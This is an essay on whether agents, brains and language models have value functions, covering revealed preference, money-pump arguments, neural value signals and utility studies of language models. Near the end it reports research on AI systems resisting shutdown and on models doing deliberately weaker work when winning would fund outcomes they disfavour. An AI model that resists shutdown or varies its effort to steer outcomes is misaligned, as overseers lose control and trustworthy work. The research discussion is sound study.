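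Sometimes there is no outcome to predict. Dawes also describes how Kenneth Hammond and colleagues used equal weights to help decide which bullet the Denver police should carry. In that dispute, a bullet's power to stop an attacker had to be balanced against the injuries it would cause and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts can estimate how each bullet performs, but the weights express how much a bystander's safety matters compared with a police officer's, and no later measurement could show that equal weights were correct.

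Exact weights can matter when people choose between goods, even though crude weights work well for prediction. The student in the earlier example scored careers for security and creativity and considered two formulas, 3s + 2c and 2s + 3c. If security and creativity vary equally across careers and are unrelated, the two formulas' scores have a correlation of 12/13, or about 0.92. Her choice of formula would therefore make little difference to the overall order of hundreds of careers. But law is high in security and low in creativity, and music is the reverse, so the formulas rank these two careers in opposite orders.

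## The claim that every agent has a value function

The student who is unsure whether to use 3s + 2c or 2s + 3c will still end up as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Some defenders of value functions think this is enough to answer the critics. They argue as follows:

1. Every agent chooses between options.
2. An agent's choices reveal how it ranks those options.
3. A ranking of options has a value function.
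4. So every agent has a value function.

If they are right, people who complain that numbers can't represent their values are objecting to something they already have.

The third step is safe for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, so the argument depends mainly on whether choices reveal a ranking of that kind. It also depends on what it means to "have" a value function, which could be any of these:

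- Some function fits everything the agent does.
- A simple function fits what the agent has done and predicts what it will do next.
- A function inside the agent produces its behaviour.
- The agent ought to have a complete ranking, and so a value function, even if it has neither yet.

The same sentence can express all four claims, so it is easy to prove the weakest and then rely on a stronger one.

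### A function that fits any behaviour

We can construct a value function for any agent by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else it could have done. The agent then always chooses the option with the highest number. If the student signs with the law firm, law gets 1 and music gets 0. If she chooses music by tossing a coin, music gets 1 and law gets 0.

Value functions can also be assigned to things that nobody would call agents. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of a retractable pen, which marks paper until someone presses the button on its end. The pen perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to marking the paper while the tip is out and 1 to leaving no mark while it is in. Another comment compares this to describing the solar system with the earth at its centre, which always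 works with enough epicycles (circles that move along other circles).

Critics have no reason to deny that such a function exists. Raz claimed that neither career is better than the other, and that a slightly higher salary would not make law better. The function exists whether or not he is right, so its existence is not evidence against him. It also doesn't help the student decide, because nobody can assign the 1 until she has acted.

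The function gives a higher number to whatever the agent does, even when another option is better by the agent's own standards. If a chess player moves her queen to a square where her opponent can take it for nothing, and groans as soon as she lets go, the function still gives that move a 1. A value function gives higher numbers to better options, which this function does only for an agent that never makes a mistake.

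### Simple functions that can fail to fit

The claim that a simple function fits someone's choices is more interesting, because it can be false. For example, the claim might be that a shopper values x kilos of coffee at U(x) dollars, and each month buys the amount that makes U(x) minus the cost as large as possible. One month coffee costs $10 a kilo and she buys 3 kilos. The next month it costs $6 a kilo and she buys 1. No function U fits both purchases, because the first implies that 3 kilos are worth at least $20 more to her than 1 kilo, and the second implies that they are worth at most $12 more.

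In the first month, U(3) − 30 must be at least as high as U(1) − 10, so the two extra kilos must be worth at least $20 to her. In the second, U(1) − 6 must be at least as high as U(3) − 18, so the same two kilos must be worth at most $12. No function U satisfies both conditions.

The shopper has also wasted money. She paid $36 for 4 kilos, but she could have bought 1 kilo in the expensive month and 3 in the cheap one for $28. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) calls an opportunity like this a money pump. It cites a general result that a set of purchases contains no money pump if and only if some function of the shopper's kind fits all of them. The function must be continuous, rise with the amount of each good and never rise faster as the amounts increase.

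Perhaps the shopper had guests in the first month. A function that treats months with guests differently would fit her purchases, and it would be useful if she always buys more coffee for guests. But if we add a new distinction for every purchase that doesn't fit, we could fit a function to any set of purchases.

People's choices also respond to things that seem to have nothing to do with the options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers the suggestion that we can model people's preferences as complete even if they are really incomplete, and attribute any misfit to random fluctuations in what people say they prefer. It replies that random fluctuations can't explain why preferences shift systematically with the presentation of the options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention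 an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A function could take those digits into account, but hardly anyone would say that the digits are part of what makes the goods worth buying.

### Armstrong's buttons

Even a function that predicts an agent's behavior perfectly may not show what the agent values. Armstrong imagines an agent, H, that can press two buttons, 0 and 1. H presses 0 every turn until an outsider presses a third button, X. H then presses 1 every turn until the outsider presses X again, when H goes back to pressing 0. This is a complete description of how H works.

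Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth. H presses button 0 four times and button 1 six times. Armstrong suggests three reward functions that H might have:

| H gets one point for | Total | What pressing X does to H |
|---|---|---|
| Each press of button 0 | 4 | Overrides what it wants, like forced brain surgery |
| Each press of button 1 | 6 | Lets it do what it always wanted, like release from a tiresome social obligation |
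| Each press of button 0 before X and of button 1 after X | 10 | Changes which button it enjoys pressing |

All three are compatible with everything H does, but someone who wants to help H should act differently depending on which is correct. If H wants to press button 0, the helper should keep people away from X. If H wants to press button 1, the helper should press X once at the start. If pressing X only changes what H enjoys, the helper can leave X alone.

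Choosing the last function because it is the only one on which H always succeeds would again assume that H never fails to get what it wants. If someone secretly drugs a man and he gives away his savings, we don't conclude that he wanted to give them away.

Some readers objected that H is too simple to have values and resembles a person even less than a thermostat does. Armstrong replied that many values people haven't examined closely behave like H, because they change in response to things that may or may not be relevant.

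Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner to produce that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour whatever it is given.

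If a woman drinks tea every morning, an observer could say that she likes tea and is good at getting what she likes. He could also say that she hates tea and always acts against her own preferences, or that she cares about nothing and drinks tea anyway. All three descriptions predict that she will drink tea every morning.

Scientists usually rule out far-fetched explanations by choosing the simplest one that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest description doesn't rule out far-fetched ones if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Adding two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, turns a sensible description into its opposite, so the opposite is about equally simple. The reward function that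 gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, is among the simplest descriptions. They conjecture that any realistic description is much more complex, since it would have to specify the size of every bias.

Choosing the wrong description matters much more than choosing the wrong units. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but flipping every sign reverses it. Some computer scientists want AI systems to learn what people want by observing them, and a system that learned the reversed rewards would work against the people it was meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system that learns this way does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

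People judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour that they can't have learned from observation alone. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes one such assumption, that people learn from experience. A small child sees a cupcake and a cricket, puts the cricket in its mouth and cries. If by the fiftieth time it reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that it prefers the cupcake. This inference is surely right, but the observations alone don't rule out that the child loves crickets and keeps getting worse at choosing them.

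So if having a value function only means that the function, combined with some planner, fits the agent's behaviour, then every agent has every reward function, including pairs that are exact opposites. Anyone who claims that the function is inside the agent needs evidence about how the agent works. *Values*, an online introduction to the subject, describes a utility function as an idealisation and says that most things we might call agents don't have a genuine one. A chess program that scores positions and picks the move leading to the highest score does contain something like one. H doesn't, since it only needs to remember which button to press. Experiments are needed to find out whether brains and AI models contain value signals, because the fact that they make choices doesn't show whether they do.

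### Whether choosing shows a comparison

The LessWrong post *A short dialogue on comparability of values* makes fun of inferring a ranking from choices. One speaker says we can compare a candlelit dinner with a sunset walk by asking a person to choose, and a person who can't choose probably values them about equally. The other asks whether a mile is heavier than an hour. People can't answer that either, but nobody concludes that the two weigh about the same. When the first speaker says that values also show in what people do, the second puts the person in a room with two buttons, one for "one mile is heavier than one hour" and one for the reverse.

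According to the post, we can ask people anything, so being able to ask a question does not show that it has an answer. This is a good reply to someone who relies on asking people questions, but it works less well against someone who relies on observing what they do. As one comment on the post explains, what happens when a person presses a button in the joke doesn't depend on what the label means. A person who chooses the dinner gets a dinner, which she may care about.

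But choosing the dinner doesn't show whether she thought it better, thought the two equally good or had no view. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that a common defense of completeness is that "people, in the end, make choices", although Savage had already discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from a missing preference.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses the small improvement argument as a test to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either, but if we add a dollar to one pot, she will take that one. Suppose she is also offered a choice between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, even when we add a dollar to the egg. She is then not indifferent between them, and has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

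Defining "at least as good" by what she is willing to choose, as a defender might, does not give her a value function either, because it makes her ranking complete but not transitive. She is willing to take the egg when she could have the album, and the album when she could have the egg plus a dollar. By this definition, the egg is at least as good as the album, and the album is at least as good as the egg plus a dollar. If the ranking were transitive, the egg would be at least as good as the egg plus a dollar, but she would never turn down the extra dollar.

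### The last apple

Sen described a more everyday case in 1993. A dinner guest is passed a bowl of fruit with a single apple in it. She would like the apple, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one.

A person may take an apple from a bowl of two but take nothing when only one is left. No function that gives one number to taking an apple and another to taking nothing fits both choices, because taking an apple must get the higher number in the first case and taking nothing must get it in the second. Economists call this menu dependence, meaning that how she chooses between two options depends on what else is available. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, makes the related point that a person's preferences between each pair of three options don't by themselves determine what she prefers when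 all three are available.

The usual repair is to describe the options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another count as different options. If taking one and leaving another gets 2, taking nothing gets 1 and taking the last apple gets 0, the numbers fit both choices. They also give some reason to expect similar choices elsewhere, such as leaving the last biscuit. This is the same repair as for salt on chips and salt on strawberries, and it makes sense because the guest herself would say that taking the last apple is a different thing to do.

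But the new descriptions make it harder to claim that choices reveal the whole ranking. The guest can never choose between taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another, because the bowl either contains another apple or it doesn't. We can infer how she ranks these two options only by comparing each with taking nothing, and this assumes that taking nothing is the same option whether she leaves one apple or two. If we distinguish those as well, her choices don't show how any option from a bowl of one apple compares with any option from a bowl of two.

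Without some limit, redescription can also make any set of choices consistent. The person who prefers the first car to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first could treat "the second car instead of the first" and "the second car instead of the third" as different options. Her preferences would then no longer run in a circle, but the same method would remove the circle from anyone's preferences. In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposed limiting redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness passes this test, while the last digits of a social security number presumably fail it. But to apply the test, we have to judge what is worth caring about, and the argument from choice was supposed to make that unnecessary.

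A similar problem arises in game theory. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money would accept $1 out of $10, but someone who cares about fairness may refuse. A commenter on the post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* says that we can simply include fairness in her utility function. The post had already asked what would be left of the original game if the payoffs were no longer the sums of money. With fairness included, the theory is consistent with her refusal, but it can no longer predict what she will do from the money alone.

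### Money pumps

A defender might admit that some agents don't have a complete ranking but argue that they ought to have one, because agents without one can give things up and get nothing in return. The best-known such argument concerns circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and starts with a. A trader offers to let her swap a for c, then c for b, then b for a, charging a small fee each time. She wants every swap, so she ends up with a again after paying three fees.

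Thornley attributes to Chang a version of the money pump that applies to incomplete preferences. The student has an offer of the law career with the raise (A+). A trader offers her the music career (B) in exchange, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. He then offers her the law career without the raise (A) for B, and she accepts again, since she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has A, although she could have kept A+.

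Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximising the average value of some function. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows when numbers can represent preferences, but it doesn't concern such strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions about how a rational agent makes a series of choices.

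In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends these assumptions at length. He accepts that the student's preferences don't force her to make either swap, and that the trader's scheme is poor because she might stop at B. But he thinks that if she does end up with A, at least one of the swaps was irrational. He argues that it can't be the second, because A+ was no longer available and she has no preference between B and A. So it was the first, which risked leaving her with something worse than A+ and had no prospect of anything better. He therefore proposes a rule of precaution, under which you should never give up an option for a further choice that could leave you with something worse but couldn't leave you with anything better.

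A student who follows the rule keeps A+ and avoids the loss. But Gustafsson then constructs a longer series of offers in which the rule itself leads to a loss. Suppose she has a law job at $60,000 and hears in advance that she will get four offers, one after another. If she accepts one, the series ends, and if she declines them all, she keeps her job. A difference of a few hundred dollars never makes her prefer law to music or music to law. She works out what to do by starting from the last offer:

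| Offer | What she might end up with if she declines | What precaution requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: music at $39,900 | Law at $60,000 | Either choice is allowed |
| Third: music at $40,000 | Law at $60,000 or music at $39,900 | Accept |
| Second: law at $59,800 | Music at $40,000 | Either choice is allowed |
| First: law at $59,900 | Law at $59,800 or music at $40,000 | Accept |

She therefore accepts the first offer and loses $100 a year, although she could have kept her job at $60,000 by declining all four. Because the rule requires this choice, Gustafsson regards the case as a forcing money pump and concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. His money-pump arguments for von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms assume completeness, so they depend on this argument.

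### Refusing what is worse than a declined option

A natural reaction to the table is that the student should decline every offer. Thornley proposes a policy that lets her do so, which is never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the simple case, she can swap A+ for B, but she then refuses A. In the longer series, if she declines law at $59,900, she won't accept it at $59,800, and if she declines music at $40,000, she won't accept it at $39,900. Declining the first offer can therefore leave her only with law at $60,000 or music at $40,000. Neither is worse than law at $59,900, and one is better, so declining is now the precautionary choice.

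The policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy forbids A because she gave up A+, but allows B. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred A to B. But she prefers A+ to A, so she would then also prefer A+ to B, and the policy would forbid B too. If it forbade every remaining option, she would have foreseen this and kept A+.

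Gustafsson replied to the proposal in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. When the student chooses between B and A, A+ is no longer available, and he sees no reason why it should still matter to her. In his book, he compares a declined option to a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket already bought. He also points out that the student could avoid the loss by completing her preferences, so wanting to avoid it doesn't by itself support Thornley's policy.

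The comparison with sunk costs is not quite fair. A person who sits through a dull play because she paid for the ticket does something she likes less than going home, whereas Thornley's policy only settles choices that an agent's preferences leave open. If both the policy and a complete ranking would prevent the loss, the threat of loss does not show that the agent needs a complete ranking. Gustafsson needs the further principle that only the options still available should affect a rational choice, even when an agent has no preference between them. He defends it in his book, but anyone who rejects it can resist his conclusion.

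*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a similar defence into a general rule. The agent considers whole plans, finds those that are acceptable to it now, and picks any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never has to accept a sure loss and never drifts into one, even if chance events affect the outcomes. The result also covers agents that make a new plan at every step, so it doesn't require the agent to stick to a plan it no longer likes.

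Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually start to act as if its ranking were complete. In one example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it had been equally free to go to the water. For agents that meet options they hadn't known about, Petersen derives a limit on how far their preferences can become complete in practice, however many choices they make.

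A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule only makes all of this happen at the first step. Once the mule has set off, a function that puts hay above water fits the rest of its walk. But that function only describes the way it went, and before it set off, a slightly fuller bucket might not have changed anything. The objection is stronger when an agent's later choices are meant to stay open. Thornley hopes that preferential gaps could keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, and a system that settled the matter in its first plan might not be much use for this.

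Later work applies money-pump arguments to agents whose preferences are already complete. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) discusses people who dislike betting on unknown odds. For example, if one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds them in unknown proportions, such a person would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and likewise for black.

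Suppose someone will draw a ball from each urn and tell her whether the colours match. If they match, the known and unknown urns are equally good bets for either colour. If they differ, a bet on red from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn does. Preferring the known urn for red then means preferring the unknown urn for black, so she can't prefer the known urn for both colours. She can therefore foresee that, for at least one colour, her preference for the known urn will disappear or reverse whatever she learns. Elga and Gustafsson argue that such a person can be led to give something up for no gain. A complete ranking of bets is therefore not enough to protect her.

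Incomplete preferences also cause other problems. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a wide enough range of options can't satisfy both von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom and a principle called Negative Dominance, which requires a person who prefers one lottery to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper recommends keeping preferences incomplete and giving up independence, so adopting a complete ranking is only one way to resolve the conflict.

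If Gustafsson is right, the student should fill the gaps in her ranking. He expects her to have a way of ranking any two options she considers, not to compare every pair in advance, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. But money pumps don't determine how she should rank law and music. She would be safe from the trader whether she put both versions of the law career above music or both below it.

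## Whether brains and AI models contain a value function

A programmer can find the number a chess program assigns to a position, raise it, and watch the program choose a different move. The claim that an internal value function produces the choices of an animal, a person or a language model needs the same kind of test.

To show that a brain or an AI model contains a value function, researchers would need to find a signal inside it that rises and falls with the value of an option, whether that's a drink, a sum of money or an evening with friends. The signal should predict what the agent chooses. Altering the signal should also alter the choice, because a signal can accompany choices without causing them. A speedometer needle rises with a car's speed, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't make the car go faster.

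Economic theory gave neuroscientists a reason to look for a value signal in the brain. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, economic models assume that people compare options on a single scale, so anyone who accepts the assumption should expect to find that scale in the nervous system. The representation theorems don't imply this, since numbers can describe preferences even if nothing in the brain corresponds to them.

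### Monkeys, mice and juice

In the best-known experiments, monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, takes four drops of apple over one of grape, and picks about equally often between one drop of grape and three of apple. A drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to this monkey. Researchers compare these values with the firing of single nerve cells.

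In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that the activity of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, varies with these values. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of cells that such studies have identified. Activity varies with the value of one offered juice in offer value cells, with which juice the monkey picks in chosen juice cells, and with the value of the juice it picks in chosen value cells.

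An offer value cell for grape juice might be responding only to the amount of grape juice. Chosen value cells are harder to explain this way, because they should fire about equally for one drop of grape and three of apple, which differ in both taste and amount. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes further evidence from cells that respond to a juice's smell, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, even though the smell hasn't changed.

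The same firing rate in an offer value cell can represent different values, depending on the range of offers. The rate rises in a straight line with the value of the offer, but *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that the line is flatter when the offers cover a wider range. For example, a cell might add 20 spikes a second between the worst offer and the best. Ten extra spikes a second would then mean a value of 2 when offers run from 0 to 4, and a value of 5 when they run from 0 to 10. This could bias choices if nothing corrected for it. Changing the range did not affect preferences in the experiments, so something later in the circuit must make the correction.

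Some experiments have also altered the signal. Applying a weak electric current to monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison between the juices without changing the value of either offer. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off a similar region in mice. The relative value of the juices then changed erratically, and the mice chose less consistently.

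Other results are less clear. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change choices, and that single cells there often don't seem to encode value separately from other information. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or switching off the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects. Researchers have also found value signals in several other regions, and interfering with those regions influences decisions. The brain may therefore contain several value signals and no single place that stores an option's value.

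### A common currency in the human brain

Brain scan studies of people cover many goods besides juice. In a 2012 review, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain compares different kinds of goods on a single scale, or common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* surveys evidence that activity in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which includes some of the orbitofrontal cortex, appears to reflect the value of money, pleasant smells and tastes, attractive faces and beautiful landscapes. In one study, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces.

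But finding the values of money and food in the same place in the brain does not show that they share a scale. A scanner measures many thousands of cells at once, and separate groups of cells in that place could respond to each. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* cites stronger evidence for a shared scale from two studies that used patterns of brain activity to predict value or preferences across categories of goods.

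Even these studies used only rewards, so the patterns might reflect salience, which is how much something stands out or matters. Winning $100 is both more salient and more valuable than winning $1. Losing $100 is also salient, but it is bad, so an experiment that includes losses can separate salience from value.

Scans record brain activity without changing it, so evidence about causes in people comes largely from brain damage. *Economic and social values in the brain* links problems in this area to indecisiveness and poor economic decisions, but also to apathy and a lack of initiative, which could make someone choose badly for other reasons. The juice experiments are therefore better evidence than the scans that a value signal affects choices, though the scans better support the claim that the signal covers different kinds of goods.

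### Choosing without stored values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the data are compatible with brains that choose without storing values. An animal that has often found food on the left might acquire a habit of going left without recording how good left and right are. A shopper might compare two phones by price, then by camera if the prices are close, without ever forming an overall score for either.

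The design of the experiments makes such possibilities hard to rule out. As *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* explains, researchers infer the values from the subject's choices and then use those values to interpret brain activity. Anything else that goes along with the choices, such as attention or preparing to move, therefore tends to correlate with the inferred values.

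*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the standard view by citing support from many methods, including studies of behaviour, response times and brain activity. This agreement is reassuring, but methods that infer value from choices can share the same weakness. The experiments with electric currents are stronger evidence for the view, because some of them show that the activity of offer value cells affects which juice a monkey picks. Anyone who thinks the monkey chooses without values has to explain what else these cells could encode. The student choosing between law and music might still decide in a completely different way because, unlike the monkey, she has not made her choice hundreds of times before.

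### Utility functions fitted to language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes, 500 in all, ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

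They then looked for numbers that fitted the answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

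The numbers predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers, including answers that the researchers had not used to fit them. The larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted number more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they get larger.

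Later studies have found a similar pattern in newer models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity. But some models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For tasks from various occupations, it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

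### What a good fit can hide

A function can predict almost all of an agent's choices even when the agent has no complete and transitive ranking. Suppose an agent makes all 45 pairwise choices among ten flats. It picks the sunny flat over the quiet one, the quiet one over the cheap one, and the cheap one over the sunny one. It ranks the other seven consistently, with two above these three and five below them. A function that follows this ranking and scores sunny above quiet and quiet above cheap predicts 44 of the 45 choices, missing only the one between the cheap and sunny flats.

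We can number the flats from 10 for the best down to 1 for the worst, with 8 for the sunny flat, 7 for the quiet one and 6 for the cheap one. These numbers predict 44 of the 45 choices, or 98 per cent, but they wrongly put the sunny flat above the cheap one. No numbers could predict all 45 choices, because the sunny flat is preferred to the quiet one, the quiet one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the sunny one. Only one of the 120 possible sets of three flats, or 0.8 per cent, forms a circle like this.

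If the circle disappears when we ask again, it may have been a slip, but if it keeps coming back, the agent has no transitive ranking of those three flats. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites research that people also choose in circles, mostly when options are almost equally good, and that serious violations of transitivity are rare once researchers allow for random error. A few circles are therefore weak evidence that either people or models lack a value function.

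A perfect fit wouldn't show that the agent uses the numbers either. The agent could follow a table of 45 answers, one for each pair of flats, copied from someone with a consistent ranking. The table contains no number for any flat. To detect the difference, we would have to change something inside the agent. Changing one entry in the table affects one choice, but changing a flat's stored score could affect all nine choices that involve that flat.

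A language model can't be using a table like this for every possible pair of outcomes, because it can compare outcomes that nobody has compared before. But it could do this by imitating how people write about similar comparisons, so good predictions alone don't show whether it first works out a value for each option.

### Answers that depend on the question

Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" also hides gaps in its ranking. When Mazeika and colleagues offered OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it always answered "A", regardless of which option was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, and found that the fitted numbers predicted other choices better when such answers were treated that way.

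But these amounts are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. The small improvement test would be to offer GPT-4o a car or $3,010. If it still answered "A" in both orders, that would suggest a gap, and giving the car and the $3,000 the same number would misrepresent its preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries. It also favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral answer, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair.

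This makes it risky to read the exchange rate as a settled view about whose life matters more. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because training may have taught the model to answer such questions neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that a model might deny a preference when asked directly but show one across many forced choices.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

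Some changes of wording matter less. *EconEvals* (2025) measured the patience of six models using 36 versions of a question with different people's names. Differences between the models explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the names had no significant effect. Changing a name is a mild test, however. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), rephrasing questions about hotel rooms had little effect on how much Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared willing to pay for various features. The effect was larger for GPT-4o and, for several features, larger still for Llama 3.3 70B, some of whose estimates were negative.

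*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models which of two countries they preferred, sometimes as part of a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the setting shifted the answers far more than paraphrasing the question did. A person who prefers Japan to Brazil would normally still prefer it in an essay, so treating the same country in different settings as different options seems less reasonable than it did for the dinner guest's last apple.

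Ford and colleagues tested whether a model's figures are consistent as amounts of money. They gave six models a description of what a user likes and asked how much the user would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model's estimates are $1,700 for a sunny flat and $1,500 for a quiet one, and both are on offer for $1,400. The sunny flat's price would have to rise by $200 to make the user indifferent between the two. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $80, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

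Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, which persisted when they averaged repeated answers. The models may still rank the flats consistently, since $200 and $80 both put the sunny flat first. The inconsistencies are in the models' estimates of what somebody else wants, so they are a reason for caution when using a model to work out a customer's value function, but only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

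### Value signals inside language models

Researchers can test a language model's internal signals more directly than a brain's, because they can read and change any of the numbers it calculates while processing text. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple formula could predict a model's fitted utilities from these numbers, and that it worked better for larger models. This shows that the numbers contain information about the utilities, but not that the model uses that information to choose.

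In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between tasks such as solving maths problems and writing fiction. From these choices they fitted a utility to each task, then looked for a pattern of internal activity that predicted the utilities. On tasks they had not used to find the pattern, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictions remained good for topics that the researchers had left out entirely.

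The pattern also changed when a model's preferences changed. Telling a model "you adore cheese" made the pattern stronger for tasks about cheese, and the change closely matched the change in its choices. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks went from 4.52 points below harmless ones to 1.15 points above them. A similar formula based on a separate system that encodes text content did not show this reversal, which suggests that the pattern reflects more than what the tasks are about.

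Finally, Gilg and colleagues altered the pattern in Gemma, strengthening it for one task and weakening it for the other. The chance that the model would choose a given task ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, depending on which task they strengthened it for and by how much. Altering the activity by the same amount in a random direction had no effect. This is much better evidence for an internal value function than a good fit to choices, but they showed this effect in only one of their two models, and the options were all tasks.

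A signal that looks like value may not affect what a model chooses. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal pattern that became stronger for particular words after researchers trained models to prefer them. Altering the pattern changed how much confidence the models expressed and how often they went back over their reasoning. But strengthening it for an option in the user's message did not make the models choose that option more often.

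In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached patterns associated with good or bad states to one of two meaningless "zones". They then stopped altering the models and let them choose a zone. The patterns affected later choices in seven models, even when all the visible text was the same. The effect was almost absent in a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and appeared during later training on which responses people prefer. This suggests that such signals affect choice partly because of that training.

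A signal that controls a model's choices may not motivate it to do anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of lives in different countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

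Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work models did for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because judges preferred the work done with an added instruction to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time. The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the prize. The fitted utilities predicted which outcome a model would pick, but not how good its work towards that outcome would be.

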